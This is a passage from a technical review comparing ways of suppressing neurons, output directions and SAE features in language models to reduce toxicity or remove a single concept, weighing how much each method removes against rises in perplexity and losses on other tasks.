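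The last two rows show that scaling activations does not by itself prevent a collapse. The constant scaling factor was presumably about 0.5, since a factor close to 1 would hardly have changed the model. AurA changed the same neurons without a collapse because it barely reduces the activations of weak detectors. For example, a neuron with an AUROC of 0.55 keeps 90% of its activation. AurA did better in this comparison because it distributes the reductions differently and makes a smaller total reduction.

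The choice of neurons also mattered. Applying DAMP to random neurons raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged.

### Two models where zeroing did better

The table compares AurA with the tuned version of zeroing in all seven models. Accuracy is the average over the five tests, in percentage points.

| Model | Toxicity: original / zeroing / AurA | Change in perplexity: zeroing / AurA | Change in accuracy: zeroing / AurA |
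|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 / 0.348 / 0.289 | −0.17 / −0.96 | −0.1 / 0.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 / 0.346 / 0.180 | −0.01 / +0.52 | +0.3 / −2.4 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 / 0.389 / 0.243 | −0.01 / +0.24 | −0.3 / −0.3 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 / 0.290 / 0.187 | +0.06 / +0.34 | +0.3 / −1.2 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 / 0.341 / 0.240 | +0.06 / +0.26 | −0.6 / −1.0 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.379 / 0.131 / 0.218 | +1.94 / +1.98 | −4.0 / +0.2 |
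| Mistral-7B | 0.380 / 0.103 / 0.173 | +0.54 / +0.72 | −0.4 / −0.1 |

On Mistral, zeroing reduced toxicity by a factor of 3.7, compared with 2.2 for AurA, and raised perplexity less. Accuracy was nearly the same with both methods, so this result contradicts the claim that scaling is gentler. The result for Llama 2 is mixed. Zeroing reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.9, compared with 1.7 for AurA, at almost the same perplexity, but it lowered accuracy by four points.

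Zeroing was tuned, unlike AurA. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because it helped very little in the other five models, and DAMP's best constant on Mistral was also 0.

Suau and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the SwiGLU layers of Mistral and Llama 2. In an older MLP, each inner neuron computes one weighted sum and passes it through a nonlinear function. A SwiGLU layer computes two weighted sums for each inner neuron, passes one through a nonlinear function to make a gate, and multiplies the gate by the other sum.

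AurA treats the two sums as separate neurons and scales them before the nonlinear function, so its cuts can compound. Suppose the gate's sum is 2 and the other sum is 3. The function turns 2 into 1.76, so the output is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Halving both sums gives 0.73 × 1.5 = 1.10, or 21% of the original output. In GPT-2's ungated layers, halving a sum of 2 leaves 43%. A retained fraction of 0.5 can therefore reduce the output much more in a gated layer. This might explain some of AurA's extra damage in these models, but it doesn't explain why zeroing removed so much toxicity.

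Later tests show that AurA does work in gated models. Rodríguez and colleagues applied it to two newer gated models and compared it with their affine map and with a simple shift, which adds the difference between the harmless and toxic means to each activation. They generated one continuation for each of 1,000 prompts and measured toxicity as the percentage of continuations that were toxic.

| Model | Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
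|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 4.2% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | AurA | 2.1% | 14.18 | 53.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Shift | 0.5% | 14.21 | 51.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Affine map | 0.6% | 14.79 | 51.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 5.8% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | AurA | 1.9% | 9.52 | 65.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Shift | 1.4% | 9.56 | 64.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Affine map | 1.4% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

AurA hardly affected MMLU scores but removed less toxicity than the other two methods. The comparison doesn't include zeroing, so it can't settle whether hard suppression is generally better in gated models. It shows that scaling isn't necessary, since the shift, which scales nothing, worked about as well as the affine map.

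### Damage that averages hide

The average over five tests hides a large loss on TriviaQA. AurA lowered Falcon-7B's score by 15.5 points, while zeroing lowered it by 0.3. On Llama 2, zeroing lowered the score by 17.2 points and AurA by 2.6. In all seven models, the method that removed more toxicity also did worse on TriviaQA. This suggests that the loss depends more on how much toxicity a method removes than on whether the method is hard or graded.

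Some of the loss comes from how TriviaQA marks answers. The original Falcon-7B answered "Baltimore" when asked where the Orioles baseball team comes from, while the AurA version answered in a full sentence and got no credit. When Suau and colleagues also accepted answers that contained the original model's answer, Falcon's loss fell from 15.5 points to about 9. They checked this only for AurA on Falcon-7B. Zeroing lowered Llama 2's average score by 4 points, of which the drop in TriviaQA accounts for 3.4, and some of that drop may also come from longer answers.

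Human annotators noticed a loss of coherence that barely showed up in perplexity. Suau and colleagues had them compare continuations from each model with and without AurA, using 100 prompts per model and five annotators per pair. On average, annotators judged AurA's continuation less toxic in 35% of comparisons and more toxic in 14%. They judged it less coherent in 32% and more coherent in 14%. Mistral's perplexity rose by only 0.72 with AurA, but annotators found its text less coherent in 39% of comparisons. For Llama 2, the figure was 50%. Suau and colleagues did not run this test on zeroing.

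How well AurA works also depends on the examples used to find the neurons. In a version of Falcon-7B trained to follow instructions, AurA roughly halved toxicity when the prompt asked for hostile text. But when the prompt asked for the words of a "combative, unethical, and foolish person", toxicity fell only from 0.767 to 0.697. Suau and colleagues think this is because the toxic comments used as examples don't necessarily cover unethical or foolish behaviour.

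Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) found a similar dependence in models that take both images and text. Their method, SGM, uses AurA's formula but computes each neuron's AUROC from 4,326 image-text pairs. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reduced the share of harmful answers from 45.0% to 4.5%. The model refused only 0.2% of requests, so refusals explain little of this reduction.

They also tried fractions that came from text alone. The table compares the two versions on 313 test examples, with general ability measured on MM-Vet, a test of questions about images.

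| Source of the retained fractions | Harmful answers | Answers under 50 tokens | General ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6% | 161 of 313 | 78.7% |
| Images and text | 6% | 3 of 313 | 92.9% |

The two versions look equally good when judged only by their harmful answers, but the text-only version often stopped after a few words. A very short answer can contain less harmful content, so the results of toxicity tests should also include answer length. Wang and colleagues did not compare SGM with zeroing, so their results show that graded suppression can work in these models but not that it works better than hard suppression.

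### Detecting toxicity and producing it

In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) object to AurA on the grounds that a neuron can detect toxic text well without making the model write it, so suppressing that neuron may do harm for little benefit. They also point out that most neurons are poor detectors. In Llama-3.1, about 19% of neurons had an AUROC above 0.5, and only 7% were above 0.55. This second point matters less for AurA, which keeps at least 90% of the activation of any neuron with an AUROC below 0.55.

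Their alternative, EigenShift, edits the last step of the model, where a matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. It has three steps:

1. Split the matrix into independent directions, of which Llama 2 has 4,096.
2. Find the directions along which the final vector is larger before toxic tokens than before harmless ones.
3. Multiply the contribution of those directions by a retained fraction.

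The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations, followed by perplexity.

| Model | Original | AurA | EigenShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 11.1% / 6.23 | 3.6% / 19.30 | 4.7% / 9.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9% / 6.26 | 6.8% / 8.26 | 4.7% / 9.89 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.8% / 22.14 | 8.1% / 20.64 | 8.0% / 21.97 |
| MPT-7B | 11.1% / 6.80 | 2.8% / 7.66 | 2.3% / 6.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 9.7% / 8.99 | 2.9% / 10.29 | 3.2% / 9.33 |

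Only in MPT-7B does EigenShift have both lower toxicity and lower perplexity than AurA. In the other models, one method has lower toxicity and the other has lower perplexity. AurA raised Llama 2's perplexity much more here than in Suau and colleagues' tests, where it rose only to 7.96.

Shaik and colleagues also report that zeroing raised Llama 2's perplexity to 43,517, whereas Suau and colleagues measured 7.92 after choosing how many neurons to zero. The increase resembles what Suau and colleagues found when they zeroed every neuron above chance in MPT-7B, so it is weak evidence against zeroing a well-chosen number of neurons.

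EigenShift barely changed accuracy on three MMLU subjects. In Llama 2, accuracy fell from 35% to 34% on algebra and from 59% to 58% on US foreign policy, and stayed at 46% on logical fallacies. These scores don't show whether the edited model still recognises toxic text, the ability Shaik and colleagues set out to protect.

Measuring the effect of changing a model's parts is a more direct way to find those that produce toxicity. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate how small changes to the final vector would affect the probability of a toxic token. Weakening the vector along the most influential directions reduced toxicity by 38% in Mistral-7B.

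*CausalDetox* (2026) compares two ways of choosing which attention heads to suppress in Llama-3-8B, ranking them either by their estimated causal effect on toxicity or by how well they predict it. Both use hard suppression, removing a head's entire output, so differences in the results come from the choice of heads. Removing the 36 heads with the largest estimated causal effect lowered toxicity by 16.4% and left perplexity near its original level. With the predictive ranking, removing 12 heads raised toxicity by 3.1%, and removing 36 nearly doubled perplexity (30.53 against 16.09).

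### Changing only the retained fraction

Shaik and colleagues' search for EigenShift's settings is a useful test of softness, although they didn't design it as one. They varied the retained fraction in Llama 2 but edited the same number of top-ranked directions each time.

| Directions changed | Retained fraction | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.9 | 8.97% | 6.23 |
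| 1,024 | 0.5 | 7.27% | 6.76 |
| 1,024 | 0.1 | 5.65% | 8.73 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 4.71% | 9.84 |
| 410 | 0 | 9.21% | 6.75 |

The fourth row matches the Llama 2 result in the EigenShift paper's main comparison. EigenShift's best-known result therefore comes from hard suppression, even though the paper describes the method as damping.

The original toxicity of 11.13% is probably too high a baseline for this table. Scaling just five directions to 90% of their strength gave 9.28% with no change in perplexity, and such a small edit is unlikely to have removed a sixth of the toxicity. With a baseline of about 9.3%, halving the strength of the 1,024 directions achieved 44% of the reduction from zeroing them, with 15% of the rise in perplexity. This is close to the earlier derivation's prediction that a half cut has half the effect and does a quarter of the damage.

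The second and last rows allow a fairer comparison because their perplexities are almost equal. Toxicity was 7.27% after halving 1,024 directions and 9.21% after zeroing 410. This 1.94-point gap is unlikely to be noise, since nearly identical light edits differed by only about 0.2 points. The result supports spreading a graded cut over more units, at least for directions in the output matrix of one model. In the search, however, zeroing gave the greatest reduction in toxicity without a collapse.

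### Comparing suppression with preference training

Developers often reduce toxicity by training the model instead of suppressing neurons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one in each pair. According to an earlier explanation, DPO makes models less toxic mainly by dampening a few toxic neurons. If so, suppressing those neurons by hand should have much the same effect.

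Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, tested this on GPT-2 Medium. They looked at MLP neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. They called a neuron toxic if its vector points in the direction of toxicity, so they selected neurons by their output vectors rather than by the inputs that activate them.

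| Change to GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.70 |
| Zero the 200 most toxic neurons | 0.405 | 22.41 |
| Zero the 200 most toxic neurons with positive activations | 0.366 | 21.83 |
| Zero the 1,000 most toxic neurons with positive activations | 0.320 | 30.04 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |

Zeroing 200 neurons with positive activations achieved about 36% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Zeroing 1,000 achieved 54% but damaged the model more than DPO did. When Yang and colleagues added up how much each neuron's change reduced writing in the toxic direction, dampened toxic neurons accounted for 31.8% of the total. In a later version of the study, which covers four models, they estimate that toxic neurons explain between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect.

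A toxic neuron with a negative activation pushes the model away from toxicity, so setting that activation to zero removes the push. DPO also uses neurons whose vectors point away from toxicity, for example by making their activations less negative. These changes are small and spread across the network.

Negative activations might also help explain the results for the gated models. In GPT-2 Medium, 87% of neurons have negative activations, compared with about half in the gated models that Yang and colleagues tested. GPT-2's nonlinear function turns a sum of −2 into −0.05 and a sum of −1 into −0.16. Halving a sum of −2 therefore makes a toxic neuron counteract toxicity more strongly, while zeroing it removes the effect. Scaling may have had this extra advantage in the older models that Suau and colleagues tested, but this is only a guess based on the arithmetic.

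Yang and colleagues reproduced DPO's effect by changing all the helpful groups of neurons together. They set each of these neurons to its average post-DPO activation, which lowered toxicity to 0.114, with a perplexity of 21.76. This is a hard edit because the new values are fixed. It worked better than DPO because it left out the neurons that DPO had made more toxic. The low perplexity may understate the damage, because they changed activations only at the last token of each prompt. A separate score for matching Wikipedia text fell from 0.193 to 0.171.

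They also found a much lighter edit that doesn't require running DPO first. It changes the activations of about 55% of the neurons by around 1%, raising or lowering each according to its sign and the direction of the neuron's vector. In all four models, this reduced toxicity more than DPO did with little change in perplexity, though the score for matching Wikipedia text fell slightly. The result supports making many small changes rather than a few large ones, but some of these changes strengthen neurons, which neither zeroing nor AurA can do.

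DPO's effect was also easy to reverse. Doubling the incoming weights of seven toxic neurons in the DPO-trained GPT-2 Medium raised toxicity from 0.208 to 0.487, slightly above its level before DPO.

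## Tests on removing one concept

Toxicity tests show little about how an edit affects closely related concepts, because their texts are labeled only for toxicity. Topic datasets label every text with one of several concepts, so researchers can remove each concept in turn and measure the effect on the others.

### Three replacements for the same activations

Haider and colleagues used DBPedia-14, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, to compare several ways of changing an activation. They removed each category from Llama-3.2-3B by changing the activations of the top 30% of neurons in a layer near the end of the network. Accuracy was 100% before the changes, as in their other Llama tests.

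The tests covered constant dampening, which is the same as DAMP, and mean replacement, a hard method that replaces each neuron's activation with its mean on Wikipedia text. Both were applied first on every input and then only inside the activation window. Adaptive dampening works only inside the window.

The table shows their results averaged over the 14 categories, with the range for perplexity in brackets. Confidence in the correct auxiliary labels started at 56%.

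| Method | Target drop (points) | Auxiliary drop (points) | Auxiliary confidence afterwards | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant dampening, every input | 70.8 | 31.8 | 29% | 3.2 (2.9–3.7) |
| Constant dampening, window | 69.5 | 23.5 | 35% | 0.66 (0.55–0.81) |
| Mean replacement, every input | 93.8 | 63.2 | 2% | 7.9 (7.4–8.8) |
| Mean replacement, window | 93.6 | 41.0 | 7% | 0.51 (0.40–0.69) |
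| Adaptive dampening, window | 69.4 | 19.1 | 42% | 0.50 (0.41–0.61) |

Perplexity depends mostly on the window. Within it, hard replacement raises perplexity about as little as adaptive dampening does, and in six of the 14 categories the increase is smaller. A hard edit with a well-chosen value thus matches the low perplexity that Haider and colleagues present as a strength of adaptive dampening. The comparison may slightly favor mean replacement, since its values and the text used to measure perplexity both come from Wikipedia.

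Softer suppression harmed the auxiliary categories less. Mean replacement inside the window lowered accuracy on them by 41 points, compared with 19 for adaptive dampening. The gap in confidence was wider. Most of Llama's confidence in the auxiliary labels remained after adaptive dampening, and almost none remained after mean replacement. But mean replacement also removed far more of the target, so part of the gap comes from stronger suppression.

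Constant and adaptive dampening are easier to compare because they lowered target accuracy by almost the same amount inside the window. Adaptive dampening lowered auxiliary accuracy by about a fifth less than constant dampening did, and raised perplexity by a quarter less. This is evidence for varying the retained fraction with the activation, but because both methods are graded, the comparison doesn't test graded against hard suppression.

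MMLU scores barely distinguish the methods. Inside the window, scores changed by −1.5 to +3.5 points, and Haider and colleagues count the increases in favour of their approach. Every change they list is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 questions. A three-point gain would then be six more correct answers, a difference that can easily arise by chance.

### How much of the target survives

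Adaptive dampening produces an average target drop of 69 points, but the drop varies widely between categories. The table compares adaptive dampening with mean replacement inside the same window. Haider and colleagues number the categories, and the names here follow the dataset's order.

| Category removed | Target drop: adaptive / mean | Auxiliary drop: adaptive / mean |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 92.7 / 100 | 21.5 / 55.1 |
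| Means of transport | 96.0 / 100 | 14.0 / 38.2 |
| Villages | 44.0 / 93.4 | 15.2 / 29.8 |
| Office holders | 34.6 / 99.5 | 26.1 / 50.2 |
| Natural places | 24.3 / 99.5 | 10.8 / 26.7 |
| Buildings | 23.6 / 29.2 | 13.0 / 33.6 |

The evidence for graded suppression is strongest for companies and means of transport, where adaptive dampening removed nearly as much of the target as mean replacement did, with well under half the auxiliary loss. It mostly failed for natural places. Llama still classified 76% of them correctly, so the small auxiliary loss there is weak evidence for the method. Adaptive dampening does better than the fixed replacements on auxiliary accuracy but not on removal, although Haider and colleagues write that it does better on every measure.

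Adaptive dampening reduced Llama's average confidence in the correct target label from 55% to 9%, so Llama was much less confident even in the categories it could still classify. For villages, its confidence fell from 42% to 0.3%, yet it still classified 56% of them correctly. This could happen if confidence is the label's probability among all possible next tokens, while accuracy depends only on which of the 14 labels ranks highest. The correct label could then rank first with a tiny probability, as long as the other labels were even less probable.

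The same effect probably explains the odd result for buildings. Mean replacement reduced confidence in that label from 81% to 0.5%, but accuracy fell by only 29 points. The edit may have lowered confidence in all the labels, leaving "building" with the highest. This would satisfy someone who wants the model to stop producing a label, but not someone who wants it to lose the distinction between buildings and everything else.

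### Two values for one setting

The retained fraction for constant dampening is uncertain because it is 0.5 in the paper's text but 0.125 in the caption above the results. How to interpret the comparison with adaptive dampening depends on which value is correct.

If constant dampening used a factor of 0.5, it would keep half of every activation in the window. Adaptive dampening keeps half only at the edges and less everywhere else, so it would be the stronger cut and should have removed more of the target and done more harm. But it removed the same amount and did less harm, which would be hard to explain.

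At 0.125, the results make more sense. Both methods then keep the same fraction of an activation that lies 0.625 standard deviations from the target's mean. Adaptive dampening cuts closer activations more than the other method does, and cuts farther ones less. About 47% of the target's activations are closer, if they are normally distributed. Inside the window, adaptive dampening keeps on average about 15% of the value of the target's activations, close to the other method's 12.5%, which is consistent with the nearly equal target drops. Its smaller auxiliary loss is also consistent with this setting, because auxiliary activations tend to lie farther from the target's mean, where adaptive dampening keeps more.

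A rough check on perplexity also suggests that 0.125 is the more likely value. If damage grows with the square of the fraction removed, keeping half of an activation should do 25% of the damage of zeroing it, and keeping an eighth should do 77%. Compared with zeroing the same share of neurons on the same dataset, constant dampening raised perplexity by 74% as much inside the window and 61% as much on every input. Both figures are closer to 77% than to 25%, but the check isn't conclusive because the square law is only reliable for small cuts.

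If so, the experiment tested a milder form of zeroing that removed seven-eighths of each activation. Its results would be weak evidence about what happens when neurons keep half their activation.

### When the mean does worse than zero

On all three datasets that Haider and colleagues tried, replacing a neuron's activation with its mean inside the window raised perplexity by about half as much as zeroing it. When applied on every input, mean replacement did more damage than zeroing. This is another puzzle, because zero may be an unnatural value for a neuron and the mean ought to do less damage.

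| Dataset | Target drop: every input / window | Auxiliary drop: every input / window | Rise in perplexity: every input / window |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 98.3 / 95.0 | 37.7 / 33.0 | 22.4 / 0.43 |
| Emotions | 86.3 / 81.4 | 66.6 / 61.6 | 7.1 / 0.50 |
| DBPedia-14 | 93.8 / 93.6 | 63.2 / 41.0 | 7.9 / 0.51 |

Zeroing whole neurons had raised perplexity by 4.6 to 5.8 on these datasets, and the supposedly gentler value raised it by up to four times as much. Replacing just the activations inside the window raises perplexity only slightly, so most of the increase must come from replacing those outside it, or from replacing both together.

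Haider and colleagues don't explain the reversal. They also don't explain why the rise on AG-News is about three times that on the other two datasets, even though the replacement means always come from Wikipedia and zeroing does about the same damage on all three. The whole-neuron figures are therefore a poor basis for deciding whether zero or the mean is the better replacement. They do show that a mean isn't necessarily safe, especially when it overrides a third of the layer on every token.

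### Five methods on Gemma's neurons

Fereidouni and colleagues ran a broader comparison on Gemma-2-2B and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They tested full masking (zeroing whole neurons), range masking, adaptive dampening, AurA and APP on AG-News, Emotions, DBPedia-14 and the two word datasets (parts of speech and names).

The methods act on different sets of neurons. On Gemma, full masking, range masking and adaptive dampening act on the 20% or 30% of neurons with the highest activations for the target, depending on the dataset. AurA acts on every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5, and APP acts on the whole layer. All of them edit the output of the last block at the token where the model gives its label.

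On AG-News, the results for Gemma's own neurons were as follows.

| Method | Kind | Target drop (points) | Auxiliary drop (points) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | Hard, every input | 28.4 | 18.7 | 16.9 |
| AurA | Graded, every input | 15.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Range masking | Hard, window | 27.6 | 19.4 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive dampening | Graded, window | 14.5 | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| APP | Graded, window | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

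APP beat every other method on all three measures. It removed more of the target than full masking did, with almost no damage to the other topics, so weaker suppression can't explain its lower damage. This is probably the strongest result for a graded method on ordinary neurons, though APP is not only softer than the hard methods but also uses the auxiliary concepts' activations to decide where to cut.

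Normalisation may explain why APP has low perplexity even though it scales down every neuron in the layer, including those that carry no information about the target. If the edit comes before the model's final normalisation, as the paper's description suggests, scaling every number in the vector by the same factor does not change the output. Only differences in scaling between neurons affect it, and these are largest for the neurons that separate the concepts well.

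AurA's suppression is graded but applies to every input, whereas range masking sets activations to zero only inside a window. Compared with range masking, AurA raised perplexity twice as much, performed the same or worse on Emotions and DBPedia-14, and performed better on the two word datasets. Here too, restricting suppression to a window matters more to perplexity than making it graded.

The table gives the three graded methods' results on the other datasets, as target drop / auxiliary drop / rise in perplexity.

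| Dataset | AurA | Adaptive dampening | APP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 12.8 / 6.5 / 1.2 | 56.7 / 40.9 / 1.2 | 27.6 / 5.1 / 0.6 |
| Emotions | 2.7 / 4.7 / 2.3 | 9.6 / 6.4 / 0.4 | 6.6 / 1.5 / 0.2 |
| DBPedia-14 | 17.0 / 7.7 / 2.8 | 23.9 / 11.8 / 0.4 | 12.6 / 1.3 / 0.1 |
| Names | 6.9 / 3.6 / 1.5 | 17.6 / 8.1 / 1.1 | 9.2 / 1.2 / 0.2 |

APP's advantage is less clear in the tests on removing one concept. It still had the lowest perplexity in every test, but on DBPedia-14 and names it removed only about a third as much of the target as the hard methods did. The hard methods also had a larger difference between target and auxiliary drops on these two datasets. On DBPedia-14, this difference was 16.9 points for full masking and 16.8 for range masking, compared with 12.0 for adaptive dampening and 11.3 for APP. On names, it was about 13 for both hard methods and 9.5 for the best graded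 method. AurA did worst of all on Emotions, where it harmed the other emotions more than the target.

Comparing range masking with adaptive dampening best isolates the effect of softness, because both act on the same neurons within the same window and differ only in the new value. Adaptive dampening reduced the rise in perplexity by between 45% and 49% on all five datasets. Haider and colleagues' figures for Llama show almost the same reduction on DBPedia-14, 45%. But adaptive dampening also removed less of the target concept every time, shrinking the target drop by between 19% (parts of speech) and 47% (AG-News).

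### DeepSeek's neurons

The results on DeepSeek's neurons are similar. Perplexity mostly rose less than on Gemma's, except with range masking on AG-News and all three window methods on DBPedia-14. Full masking raised perplexity by between 1.4 and 6.9. APP had the lowest rise on four datasets and the second lowest on parts of speech, where its 0.27 was slightly more than AurA's 0.25.

On AG-News, APP and adaptive dampening removed the target topic about equally well, lowering performance on it by 19.3 and 19.1 points. APP lowered performance on the other topics by 0.9 points, compared with 6.9 for adaptive dampening, and raised perplexity by 0.18, compared with 0.49. Both methods are graded, so APP's advantage must come from another difference between them, such as its use of the other topics' activations or its wider choice of neurons.

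AurA did best on DBPedia-14, where it lowered target accuracy by 24.1 points and auxiliary accuracy by 3.0. But it had done poorly on the same dataset in Gemma, and on AG-News it lowered target accuracy by only 2.9 points. A method's ranking on one model and dataset is a poor predictor of its ranking on another.

Fereidouni and colleagues report one run of each experiment. They repeated some, including AG-News, and got identical results. These repeats used the same data and settings, so they test whether the code is stable but not how much the figures would vary with different examples.

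### The same methods on SAE features

The researchers then applied all five methods to SAE features. The SAE turns the layer's vector into features, the method scales or zeroes some of them, and the SAE turns the result back into a vector. They left out any feature active on fewer than 10% of a concept's examples, because it would have too little data to estimate its distribution.

The tests used four SAEs for Gemma, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 features, and one for DeepSeek. The SAEs also differ in sparsity, the average number of features active at once. The table shows results for DBPedia-14 on Gemma's sparsest SAE, which has about 65,000 features, with an average of 93 active at once.

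| Method | Target drop (points) | Auxiliary drop (points) | Drop in auxiliary confidence (points) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | 41.3 | 13.8 | 20.1 | 3.9 |
| Range masking | 41.2 | 15.9 | 16.3 | 0.4 |
| Adaptive dampening | 41.1 | 18.9 | 13.4 | 0.3 |
| AurA | 41.3 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| APP | 41.1 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

All five methods removed the target equally, so their side effects are easy to compare. AurA and APP did much less harm than the rest. Adaptive dampening is graded, but it reduced accuracy on the auxiliary categories more than either hard method did, though it reduced confidence slightly less. AurA and APP both use information about the other concepts, while adaptive dampening uses only information about the target. In these tests, whether a method uses information about other concepts predicts how much harm it does better than whether it is graded.

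Methods with equal target drops may still differ in strength, however. A drop of 41 points seems to be the largest possible, since five methods reached it and none exceeded it. Once a method has removed all the target accuracy it can, a stronger cut can only add harm. A milder setting might have avoided some of the damage from full and range masking without shrinking the target drop.

On parts of speech, full masking with the same SAE lowered accuracy by 67.6 points on both the target and the auxiliary concepts, which looks like a complete collapse. Range masking and adaptive dampening lowered auxiliary accuracy by nearly as much, 62.4 and 57.9 points. AurA lowered target accuracy by 61.5 points and auxiliary accuracy by 20.9.

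Accuracy can also stay high when the model's confidence collapses. On AG-News with this SAE, full masking had the best difference between target and auxiliary accuracy of any method, 60.2 points against 60.1 for APP. But it reduced confidence in the correct label by 43 points for both the target and the three auxiliary topics. Auxiliary accuracy held up only because the correct labels still ranked above the others. APP lowered target confidence by 41 points and raised auxiliary confidence by three.

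Across all the Gemma experiments, APP achieved a better difference on SAE features than on ordinary neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, AurA in all 40, and full masking in only 19. Zeroing a whole feature also removes any other concepts it carries, so full masking benefits less than it might from more specific units. In a smaller test on two of the same SAEs, Haider and colleagues also found that range masking did less damage to the other categories and to perplexity than zeroing whole features.

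Suppressing features in DeepSeek's SAE harmed predictions on ordinary text far more than suppressing DeepSeek's own neurons. Perplexity rose more with every method and on every dataset. APP generally did well, and the largest exception was on parts of speech.

| Method on DeepSeek's SAE features | Target drop (points) | Auxiliary drop (points) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AurA | 42.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
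| APP | 32.5 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| Adaptive dampening | 37.5 | 3.6 | 12.2 |
| Range masking | 42.0 | 6.7 | 15.4 |
| Full masking | 42.2 | 17.7 | 23.1 |

AurA, which scales each feature by one fixed fraction and uses no window, did better than APP on all three measures. So a window doesn't always keep perplexity low. On this SAE, range masking raised perplexity six times as much as AurA did, whereas on Gemma's neurons for AG-News, AurA raised it more.

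The results for emotions on this SAE were also strange. All five methods lowered target accuracy by 9.8 points and auxiliary accuracy by less than one, so accuracy doesn't show which is best. Full masking had the best confidence score, but only because confidence in the correct auxiliary labels rose by 41.5 points. The score treats this rise as a success, even though removing one concept should leave the other labels' probabilities mostly unchanged.

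### Predicting selective removal

Selective removal tends to work better where a model's units separate the concepts well, as Fereidouni and colleagues found with the Jensen–Shannon distance. They calculate this separability score for each neuron or feature from its distributions of activations for the k concepts:

1. Average the k distributions into one mixture.
2. Compute the entropy of the mixture, which measures how spread out its values are.
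3. Subtract the average entropy of the separate distributions. The result is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
4. Take the square root and divide by √(log₂ k), so that the score runs from 0 to 1.

The layer's score is the average over its units. As a formula, with H for entropy in bits and M for the mixture:

score = √(H(M) − average H of the k distributions) ÷ √(log₂ k)

Suppose a neuron's output is either low or high, and it is high on 90% of texts about one concept and 10% of texts about another. In an equal mixture of the two distributions, the output is high half the time, so the entropy is 1 bit. Each distribution alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The divergence is the difference, 0.53 bits, and the score is its square root, 0.73. If the percentages are 70 and 30 instead, the score is 0.34, which is about the average for Gemma's neurons. With two concepts, a score of about a third therefore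 means that the neuron's output is only modest evidence of which one is present.

The table compares the layer's score with the average difference between target and auxiliary drops, in percentage points. Each figure is an average over the five datasets. "Partial methods" are the four methods other than full masking.

| Units | Separability | Difference: partial methods | Difference: full masking |
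|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's neurons | 0.35 | 10.6 | 11.0 |
| 16,000 features, 285 active | 0.49 | 30.9 | 11.9 |
| 65,000 features, 197 active | 0.55 | 34.9 | 19.2 |
| 16,000 features, 116 active | 0.56 | 30.0 | 19.2 |
| 65,000 features, 93 active | 0.61 | 36.8 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek's neurons | 0.36 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek's SAE features | 0.67 | 40.7 | 26.7 |

Larger and sparser SAEs separate concepts better. Part of this improvement comes from the scoring rule, which gives a unit the maximum score of 1 if it is active for only one concept. SAE features can reach that score because they are usually inactive, but ordinary neurons can't because they are always active.

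On ordinary neurons, the partial methods were no more selective than full masking in Gemma and barely more so in DeepSeek. Their advantage in selectivity appears only when the units are well separated. This makes sense because a method that treats activations differently depending on their values needs those values to differ between concepts.

The correlations given earlier, 0.771 for the partial methods and 0.657 for full masking, cover all 35 combinations of dataset and units. For the partial methods, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.66 among the ten neuron settings and about 0.56 among the 25 SAE settings. The relationship therefore holds within each group but is weaker than the overall 0.771.

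Starting accuracy may also contribute. A model that classifies only 41% of a category correctly can't lose more than 41 points, however selective the method is. AG-News has high separability on most SAEs and also starts with higher accuracy than Emotions, so the effects of separability and starting accuracy are hard to tell apart.

Selectivity correlates with separability to a similar degree within each method: 0.765 for AurA, 0.744 for APP, 0.714 for adaptive dampening and 0.702 for range masking. Range masking is a hard method, yet its correlation is almost as high as those of the graded methods. Well-separated activations help any method that can distinguish them, whether it scales them down or sets them to zero.

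## Checking whether a gentler method is better or only weaker

On AG-News, adaptive dampening lowered Gemma's accuracy on the other topics half as much as full masking did, but it also lowered accuracy on the target topic only half as much. The table uses Fereidouni and colleagues' figures for Gemma's own neurons to show how many points of target accuracy each method removed for every point lost on the other topics.

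| Method | Target loss (points) | Auxiliary loss (points) | Target loss per auxiliary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | 28.4 | 18.7 | 1.5 |
| Range masking | 27.6 | 19.4 | 1.4 |
| Adaptive dampening | 14.5 | 9.4 | 1.5 |
| AurA | 15.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| APP | 35.6 | 0.8 | About 45 |

Judged by accuracy alone, adaptive dampening looks like full masking at half strength, but it raises perplexity far less. APP is more selective, though its exact ratio is imprecise because the auxiliary loss is so small that rounding could put the ratio anywhere between 42 and 47.

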